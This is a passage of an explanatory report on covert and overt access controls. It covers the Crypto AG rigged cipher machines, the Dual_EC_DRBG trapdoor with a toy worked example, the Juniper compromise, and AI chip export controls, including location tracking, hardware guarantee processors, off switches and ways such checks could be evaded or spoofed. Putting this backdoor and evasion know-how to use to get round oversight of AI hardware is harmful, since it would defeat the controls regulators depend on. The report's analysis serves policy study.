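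They also dispute how well the police have managed without escrow. Blaze notes that American investigators encountered encryption in only 6 of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often find an unencrypted copy, or the key, on a computer at one end. Baker said in 2021 that the harm was just beginning to appear, because unbreakable encryption had only recently reached the mass market. Blaze's figures can't be used to test that claim, since they predate the encryption now built into popular telephones and messaging services. The figures also leave out any wiretaps that the police never requested because they expected encryption to make them useless.

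In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups belonging to users anywhere in the world. Apple held no key to backups made with the strongest version of its service, and it stopped offering that version in Britain rather than change the design. Its British customers therefore lost a protection against thieves as well as the police. American officials objected to the order and said in August that Britain had dropped it, but by October newspapers were reporting a new one limited to British users.

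## Secretly weakened encryption: Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG

The Clipper chip's intended targets could avoid it because the government had announced that it would hold the keys. American intelligence agencies had much more success with access they kept secret. For almost fifty years the CIA secretly owned a leading maker of cipher machines, and in the 2000s the NSA promoted a random-number generator whose output it could very probably predict.

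### How the CIA came to own a cipher company

Boris Hagelin, the founder of the Swiss company Crypto AG, had designed a portable cipher machine that American troops carried in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he built a better one, which briefly defeated American code-breakers. They worried that if any government could buy it, they would be unable to read much of the world's encrypted messages.

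In *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post article, Miller (2020) described what followed, drawing on an internal CIA history completed in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. The Daily Herald ran the same article as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

In 1951 Hagelin made a secret agreement over dinner with his friend William Friedman, the American cryptologist. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved, and older, weaker ones to everybody else. The United States would compensate him for lost sales, with up to $700,000 in advance. The agreement worked like an export control, but it covered a company in Switzerland, where American licensing offices had no authority.

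The NSA began to weaken the machines themselves when Hagelin needed help replacing gears with electronics. Many cipher machines produce a long stream of random-looking characters and combine it with the message. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a circuit could produce a stream that seemed endless but repeated after a fairly short interval. A repeating stream reuses the key, as Soviet agents had done in the 1940s. In 1967 Crypto released its first all-electronic model, the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

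Hagelin was nearly 80 by then, and the CIA feared losing the arrangement if he sold the company or died. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names behind shell companies, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

### What the rigged machines yielded

Crypto made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. It sold equipment to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. Fewer received rigged machines, but neither history, as Miller reports them, gives the number. The BND sold its share to the CIA for $17 million in 1993, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018, when it sold off what was left of the company.

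The NSA still had to intercept each message and break its encryption, but the rigging let it finish in seconds some tasks that might have taken months. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign-government messages that NSA code-breakers decoded came from Crypto machines. During Iran's war with Iraq, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent on Crypto machines and could read 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's traffic.

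Inman, the NSA's director when the Iranian hostage crisis began in 1979, told the Post's reporters that the agency could answer about 85 per cent of the time when President Carter asked how Tehran was reacting to a message. Inman's public warnings about academic research that year were meant to protect sources like Crypto AG.

Most of these figures come from the people who ran the operation, who had good reason to describe it as a triumph. The rest of the story has independent support. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found no reason to doubt that the CIA history was authentic, although some of the history's details about Switzerland were wrong.

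The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto's links to the West, so they never bought from it. The NSA learned something about them from the messages of countries that dealt with them. But secret access, like the export rules and Clipper, worked least well against the most careful adversaries.

### Decades of suspicion

Crypto's own engineers came close to discovering the secret several times. Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch found that they could break one machine by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Caflisch then designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared being unable to break it. The company had built fifty machines with the new design before managers noticed, and it sold them to banks to keep them away from governments.

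In 1977 Crypto AG dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, who had apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission. That year a former head of research at the company told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned it and had it build weaknesses into exported machines. According to GPDel, the Swiss army's signals office did not manage to borrow a suitable machine from a neighbouring country until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The circuits did not quite match the user manual, but the difference could have been innocent.

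According to the German history, the owners required that any weakness pass the usual statistical tests and look like human error if found. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its Crypto machines had let Britain read its messages. Crypto sent its scientific adviser, a mathematics professor whom the CIA had recruited, to Buenos Aires. He blamed an old speech scrambler and called the main product "unbreakable", and Argentina kept buying from Crypto.

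In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the rigging. He came home nine months later and began telling journalists about his suspicions. Former employees supported him on Swiss television, and in 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* described NSA officials visiting the company in the 1970s. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, fairly called the Post's revelations "not new news", because specialists had known about the rigging for years. But they had lacked documentary proof of who owned the company.

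### How someone could predict Dual_EC_DRBG

By the 2000s, most encryption ran on ordinary computers and used published ciphers. An agency that wanted hidden access could no longer rely on owning one manufacturer, but it could look for a weakness in something many programs shared, such as how they generated keys.

A computer follows fixed instructions, so it can't easily produce anything random. It usually collects a little unpredictable data and uses a generator to stretch this into a long series of numbers. Dual_EC_DRBG is a generator that does this using a secret number, called its state, and two published constants.

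The Diffie-Hellman example from 1976 also illustrates the trick. Let the constants be 3 and 11, and let the secret state be 6. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17.

1. The generator raises 3 to the power of the state. The result, 15, is its output.
2. It raises 11 to the power of the state. The result, 8, becomes the new secret state.
3. It raises 3 to the power of the new state, which gives the next output, 16.

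Someone who sees only the 15 should be unable to predict the 16. But if the person who chose the constants produced 11 by raising 3 to the seventh power, that person can raise the output, 15, to the seventh power to get the new state, 8, and then calculate every later output. This is the same arithmetic that two strangers use to agree on a secret key, except that the generator's user does not know that the second person exists.

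The real standard replaces these small numbers with points on an elliptic curve, which a computer can combine according to a fixed rule. It also drops 16 bits from each output, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities and check them against the next output, which a computer can do quickly. Finding the hidden relationship between the two constants is as hard as breaking the elliptic-curve encryption that banks and governments use. Whoever chose the constants could therefore have access that nobody else could use or prove to exist.

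Dual_EC_DRBG endangered users because programs use the same generator for public and secret random numbers. When a browser connects to a secure website, each side first sends random data unencrypted. If a computer uses Dual_EC_DRBG to generate both that data and its secret key, an eavesdropper who knows the backdoor can calculate the key from the data.

### From standard to withdrawal

The NSA wrote Dual_EC_DRBG and supplied its constants without explaining how it had chosen them. NIST approved it in 2006 as one of four recommended random number generators. It was far slower than the other three, and researchers had already shown that its output was slightly uneven. Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had described the possible trapdoor in a 2005 patent application.

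In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short talk at a cryptography conference on a possible backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. They made their own pair of constants with a known relationship and showed that 32 bytes of output were enough to recover the generator's state. They did not accuse the NSA of doing the same. NIST kept the standard. It let users generate their own constants, but products seeking government certification were supposed to use the official ones.

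The evidence about the NSA's intentions came from Edward Snowden, a former contractor who leaked agency documents in 2013. According to news reports that September, summarised in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016), the NSA spent $250 million a year on a programme to make commercial systems easier to exploit, partly by trying to "influence policies, standards and specification". The reports gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. Nobody has published the hidden number, so the case against the NSA rests on the leaked documents and the design. Together they are convincing, since the NSA could have avoided suspicion by choosing the constants in a way that anyone could check.

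NIST advised against the generator within days and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, an NSA official, called his agency's failure to drop its support after the 2007 warning "regrettable", but he did not admit that the agency had built a trapdoor.

RSA Security had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its widely used BSAFE software in 2004, before NIST approved it. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make it the default. RSA denied that it had agreed to use a generator it knew to be flawed. In the 1990s its president had been among the loudest opponents of key escrow. If the report is right, the NSA used a modest contract to win cooperation from a company that, under earlier managers, had resisted years of public pressure.

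### The Juniper break-in

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewall software. Stephen Checkoway and other researchers reconstructed what had happened by comparing versions of the software.

Juniper had added Dual_EC_DRBG in 2008, using its own constant instead of the NSA's. Juniper meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden it from eavesdroppers, but a programming error skipped that step. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced the constant with another. Anyone who knew the number behind the new constant could decrypt customers' private connections through the firewalls. Juniper didn't notice the change for more than three years.

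Nobody has publicly established who did it. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing people involved in the company's investigation, that the intruders belonged to a group linked to the Chinese government. The intruders only had to change one constant, without stealing the NSA's secret number or writing a new backdoor, because the rest of the mechanism was already in the product.

According to GPDel, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service began collecting technical details of Crypto AG's rigged machines in 1993 so that it too could break their encryption, at first without American consent. The Swiss were friendly to Washington, and whoever broke into Juniper probably was not, but in both cases the designers of a hidden weakness could not stop others from using it.

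### When covert access works

Crypto AG had few serious competitors for much of the Cold War, and its owners worked to keep it that way. The CIA gave Hagelin money for marketing so that other firms would not win government contracts. Under its later owners, the company bribed officials and spread rumours about rivals. When encryption moved into software in the 1990s, customers had many more suppliers, and Crypto survived only on American subsidies. It still produced intelligence because some governments, especially in poorer countries, never got round to replacing their machines.

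Most buyers also had no way to examine what they bought. GPDel believes that Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, and considers it important that the authorities could check the equipment or even influence its design. But inspection takes unusual skill, as the signals office's inconclusive test showed. Anyone could read Dual_EC_DRBG's full specification, and outsiders spotted the danger before or soon after its approval, but the warning had little effect on customers who never checked which generator their software used. A few manufacturers make nearly all advanced AI chips, and buyers can hardly check billions of transistors, so fears of hidden controls in those chips are reasonable even without evidence that any exist.

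Secrecy mattered in both operations, but it did not have to be perfect. Crypto AG survived a dismissed engineer, a police inquiry and a television exposé because each had a possible innocent explanation. Dual_EC_DRBG survived the 2007 warning for the same reason. It lost its official approval because of leaked documents about the NSA's intentions, which customers could not dismiss as a coincidence or a programmer's mistake.

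### What discovery cost

NIST depends on trust because most of the companies and foreign governments that use its standards are free to ignore them. In 2014 a panel of outside experts told it to hire more cryptographers and rely less on the NSA. The NSA's other proposals suffered too. It had asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to add two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, to a standard for small devices. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all friendly countries, feared that the agency wanted the ciphers adopted because it could break them. Several cited Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO rejected both ciphers for that standard the next year, though nobody had found a trapdoor in either.

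The damage to companies is harder to measure. Several speakers withdrew from RSA's 2014 conference in protest. In August 2013, before the reports on Dual_EC_DRBG, a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, projected that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years because of the Snowden disclosures. Because of the Crypto affair, GPDel concluded that the Swiss government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers, a rule that would also exclude honest American firms.

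### The suspected curves

Suspicion spread to a set of elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000. Each has the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, calculated with remainders after division by a large prime. The designers produced each *b* by putting a starting value, or seed, through a scrambling function. The NSA supplied the seeds, and Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the agency did not explain them. Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) points out that these seeds are different from the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG.

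The scrambling function prevented anyone from picking a weak *b* and working backwards to a seed. But the NSA might have tried an enormous number of seeds until one gave a curve that only it knew how to break. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible for the seeds, recalled making them from a joke about himself and a colleague. He could not remember the wording, and died in 2023 without managing to reconstruct it.

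In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic, using the company's AI model Claude, found that his memory had been wrong. The NSA had started an ordinary random-number generator from the computer's clock and tested its outputs in order until one gave a suitable curve. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that started at 1:52 a.m. Greenwich time on 16 August 1997. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program.

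This leaves very little room for a trapdoor. The most specific theory requires a choice among about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds, or 70 bits of freedom. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in a two-year period, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits. That is about a trillion times fewer than the theory requires. The procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, which is still unexplained, but Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves more than accounts for the extra choice this could have given the NSA.

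Most specialists had already trusted the NIST curves, and Valsorda noted in 2023 that they protected much of the web. But Cook's *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) says the suspicion held back their adoption. As late as March 2026, Chia's *trusting the curve* cited Dual_EC_DRBG as the reason P-256's unexplained origin was worth discussing. Chia, a blockchain company, uses a competing kind of signature, so it stood to gain from the doubt, but the NSA's conduct had made the argument credible.

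The NSA could not clear itself because it had kept no record showing that its procedure was innocent, and few people would have taken its word. The explanation came from outside the agency, 13 years after the Snowden disclosures. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival, but governments and companies are preparing to replace both with post-quantum cryptography.

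## Tracking and remote control of AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The encryption controls of the 1990s were weakest against software, because anyone with one copy could make more. Copying an advanced AI chip requires a factory that costs billions of dollars, so since 2022 the American government has aimed most of its AI controls at chips. Some members of Congress want exporters to be able to show where each chip has gone.

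### Why the controls moved to hardware

Very few companies can produce advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. All three are in the United States or in places friendly to it, and American rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Chips are also easier to count than programs because each has a serial number, and large groups need special buildings and a lot of electricity.

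Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so smugglers have to make many shipments, and each one gives the authorities another chance to catch them. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, because the copy is as good as the original. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Eight of the newest can run Kimi K3, so chip controls affect who can train frontier models much more than who can use them.

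### The export rules and Beijing's response

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chips sent to China that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions that computed just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the department closed that gap by requiring licences based on computing performance alone.

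The department measures performance by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each value it works on. The main limit is 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 change, scores about 2,400. The H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it scores about 15,800.

The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it required a licence even for the H20, then said in July that it would grant licences. In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent levy. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect the levy as a tariff.

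Beijing was slow to accept the offer. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that it discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the H200, even though the chip was better than the available domestic ones, because it wanted them to buy Chinese chips. In July 2026 an American commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

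By then, Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that buyers had to say how many chips they wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. The first deliveries arrived in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, explains that most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company still had to stay outside the mainland.

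On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, although the US government still allowed these sales. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive six days later. On 30 November Nvidia said that Congress and the administration should decide which chips could go to "countries of concern" and in what quantities, so sales could resume.

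Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The limit is a total performance score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

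The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It formally abolishes the control number for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025, so the government's standing AI export rules now concentrate on hardware. Nvidia says it will apply the remote-access rule worldwide but wants Congress to authorise the rule, which suggests the Commerce Department's existing powers may not be enough.

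### Evidence of smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Several hundred thousand chips would be enough to train a frontier model, but 10,000 might not be.

Prosecutions are firmer evidence that smuggling happens, but they cover only smugglers who were caught. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* says the smugglers falsified shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. The department announced the case on the same day Trump approved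 sales of the H200, according to *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*.

A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware (Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*). Two senators then asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Huang's earlier remarks on smuggling had misled the officials who licensed Nvidia's sales (Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026)).

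On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is credible because it did not help his company. Huang gave no estimate of the scale of the smuggling, and said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

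Senators asked Jensen Huang about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying that when Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres, "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. Nvidia's inspectors could visit a data centre and still not know what was in it, which is a good argument for having the chips provide some evidence.

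### Measuring where a chip is

The simplest form of tracking measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures the delay.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has travelled to the chip and back in that time, so the chip can be at most 150*t* kilometres away.

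Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km, because no signal travels faster than light, and it is probably within 400 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. It is therefore not in China. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

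A smuggler can make a chip appear farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it appear nearer, because the reply cannot travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence of where the chip is, while a slow one might mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not always from the Malaysian city just across the strait, and it cannot show which building a chip is in.

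The method also depends on keeping the chip's private key secret, since anyone who extracted it could respond from another machine. A chip disconnected from the internet can't respond, so somebody has to go and look for it. Even a perfect location check would miss the problem that the November rule addresses. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the check will show where the chip is but not who is using it.

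Location checking is the most mature of the monitoring proposals. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that estimates where chips are from server data and the delay in the server's communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, but gave no starting date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a single frontier training run can use and a small part of what Nvidia has sold.

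Honest customers have a reason to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia said his firm would adopt the tool if it helped them get approval, although he worried that the new rules would slow business with properly vetted buyers. Smugglers will not install it, so the tool is most useful for accounting for legitimate chips, which lets inspectors concentrate on the missing ones.

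### Reporting how chips are used

Cloud companies already measure how much computing each customer uses, because they charge for it. A rule could require them to tell the government when a customer uses many chips together for weeks, as developers do when they train frontier models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

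Such reports would show how large a computation was and the name on the account, but not what the computation was for. A large job might be training a language model or simulating the climate. A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies or rent through a subsidiary, which is why the November rule depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered.

A company that owns its chips has no cloud provider to report on it, so some researchers want the chips to keep a signed record of the computations they run. Nvidia's tool can already use cryptography to check that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but methods for producing a trustworthy record of training are much less developed.

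*The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends recording training runs on the chip as a defence against people who remove the safeguards from open-weight models. This looks like a poor use of such records, because removing safeguards can take so little training that the job would hardly stand out among ordinary work. The records are better suited to finding large, undeclared training runs.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

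The most ambitious proposal would put a second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip, to check or enforce compliance with rules on the chip's use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls the second processor a "guarantee processor". The device would disable itself if someone tried to open the enclosure.

The processor could prove that a data centre had followed an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs, without revealing the data or the weights to inspectors. It could also block forbidden work, or run only with a current operating licence. It could not prove anything about older chips without the mechanism, so governments would have to register those separately and look for hidden stockpiles.

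Rival countries would have to trust the device, and Aarne and Petrie expect them to fear backdoors, mentioning suspicions about DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The suspicion about the design of DES's tables proved mostly wrong and the one about Dual_EC_DRBG very probably right, but buyers could not reliably tell the difference at the time. One proposed solution is to include two guarantee processors, each made by a different group of countries, and stop the chip whenever they disagree. Neither side could then secretly permit a forbidden use, but either could still stop the chip by making its own processor disagree.

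Inspectors would also have to check that factories had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest picking about one finished device in 1,000 at random and testing it extensively. If an attacker slipped in *n* compromised devices, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance that random inspection catches at least one compromised device is about 63 per cent if there are 1,000 of them, but only 0.1 per cent if there is one. Random inspection is therefore a reasonable defence against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but a very weak one against the theft of a model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough. They propose other safeguards, such as distributing devices to customers at random.

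Engineers could adapt existing security chips for a simple version, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that these are secure enough for an international agreement. Nobody has deployed the complete system. It would also need an international body to oversee factories, and governments have not begun to create one.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Its main provision gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

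The definition covers software, hardware and physical measures such as periodic visits to the buyer's data centre. The department would choose among them, so the act could become law without requiring any new technology in the chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that a dishonest owner with enough warning could move the evidence. Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed makes this a serious weakness.

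The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. But Nvidia's decision to require its own location tool makes it hard to argue that the simpler forms of tracking are impossible.

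Supporters want to add the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They also hope to include two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which is meant to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment closer to America's. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains in July (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

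Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support improved their prospects considerably, but Congress had not yet passed them.

### Backdoors and off switches

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking but published no evidence of a backdoor. Beijing also had a commercial motive for raising doubts, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

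Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August with a statement called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He denied that Nvidia's chips contained any of these and opposed adding them. He argued that a control built permanently into hardware gives attackers a single weakness to exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as proof. He did not object to optional software that customers control. Fleet Intelligence began as such software but will soon be compulsory for some customers.

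Clipper is a weak comparison for location checks. Its escrowed keys would have let officials decrypt private conversations, whereas a location check only measures the delay in a reply and does not need access to the customer's data. A record of where a foreign army keeps its chips would still interest an intelligence agency, but someone who broke into the tracking system would not get the data on the chips.

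An off switch is much more like key escrow. Somebody would have to hold the secret that authorises a shutdown, and whoever stole it might be able to stop thousands of data centres at once. Dividing the secret among several agencies, as Clipper's designers did, would not reduce that damage. A chip that needs regular permission to keep running has a similar weakness, because an attacker could block the permission. The owners of a disabled data centre would know immediately, however, whereas a thief with Clipper's keys could have listened for years unnoticed.

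Foreign buyers would also have to worry about the US government using the switch as intended. Open-weight models would protect them much less against losing access to American AI if the models ran on chips that the government could turn off.

### Whether the controls slowed China

Feith (2026), a former national security official, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that export controls were important for preserving America's technological advantages. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the controls a "cautionary tale" and argue that Chinese developers came closer to the frontier during three years of tightening restrictions, which also pushed China to build cheaper technology of its own.

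The gap might have shrunk faster without the controls, so its shrinking does not show that they failed. Chinese companies' behaviour is better evidence of whether they worked. Moonshot ran short of chips after launching Kimi K3, and analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said that Beijing allowed some H200 purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". A government trying to protect its own chipmakers would hardly have done this if they could already supply everything its AI companies needed. Smugglers also would not risk prison for chips that their customers could easily replace.

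The argument that the controls hastened Chinese substitutes also has merit. James writes that Chinese chips had cornered their home market by August 2026. Huang, who had a great deal of revenue at stake, has long argued that abandoning the Chinese market harms America, and some of Nvidia's lost sales did go to Chinese rivals. But the controls explain only part of the shift, because Beijing was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022 and restricted imports even when Washington was willing to allow them.

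The encryption controls also helped foreign competitors such as the German company Brokat, which could find the programmers and published mathematics it needed in Germany. Chinese chipmakers, by contrast, need manufacturing equipment that only a few companies can supply, and the United States and its allies restrict much of it. The chip controls therefore have a better chance of causing a long delay, but the delay will shrink as Chinese factories improve, whatever tracking Washington requires in American chips.

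## Government review of frontier models before release, 2023 to 2026

Chip controls affect who can train a frontier model, but they don't show what the finished model can do. Since 2023 the US government has tried to learn this before public release, first by requiring developers to report their tests and later by asking to examine the models.

### Reporting duties and early proposals for licences

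On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Developers had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how they were protected, and share the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

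Officials could read the reports but could not use the order to stop a release. The White House said in January 2024 that the department had begun to compel reports, but these were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then nobody had publicly identified a released model above the main threshold, so the reporting requirement ended before anyone could see how it worked on the models it was meant to cover.

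In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September, but Congress did not create one. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

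Voluntary testing lasted longer than compulsory federal reporting. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House they would test their systems before release. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give government testers early access to their models, through the body now called CAISI. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Compulsory reporting moved to the states, where a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

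### The executive order of June 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic's first Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, prompted the White House to prepare an order on testing. The draft would have let companies submit models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft.

Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. David Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters that America was leading China and he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

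He signed a revised version on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two main changes. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Commerce Department gained a consulting role.

The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

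1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well a model can hack.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who can use the model to strengthen their defences.

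The 30 days end at the first limited release, so the public may have to wait longer. The order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model.

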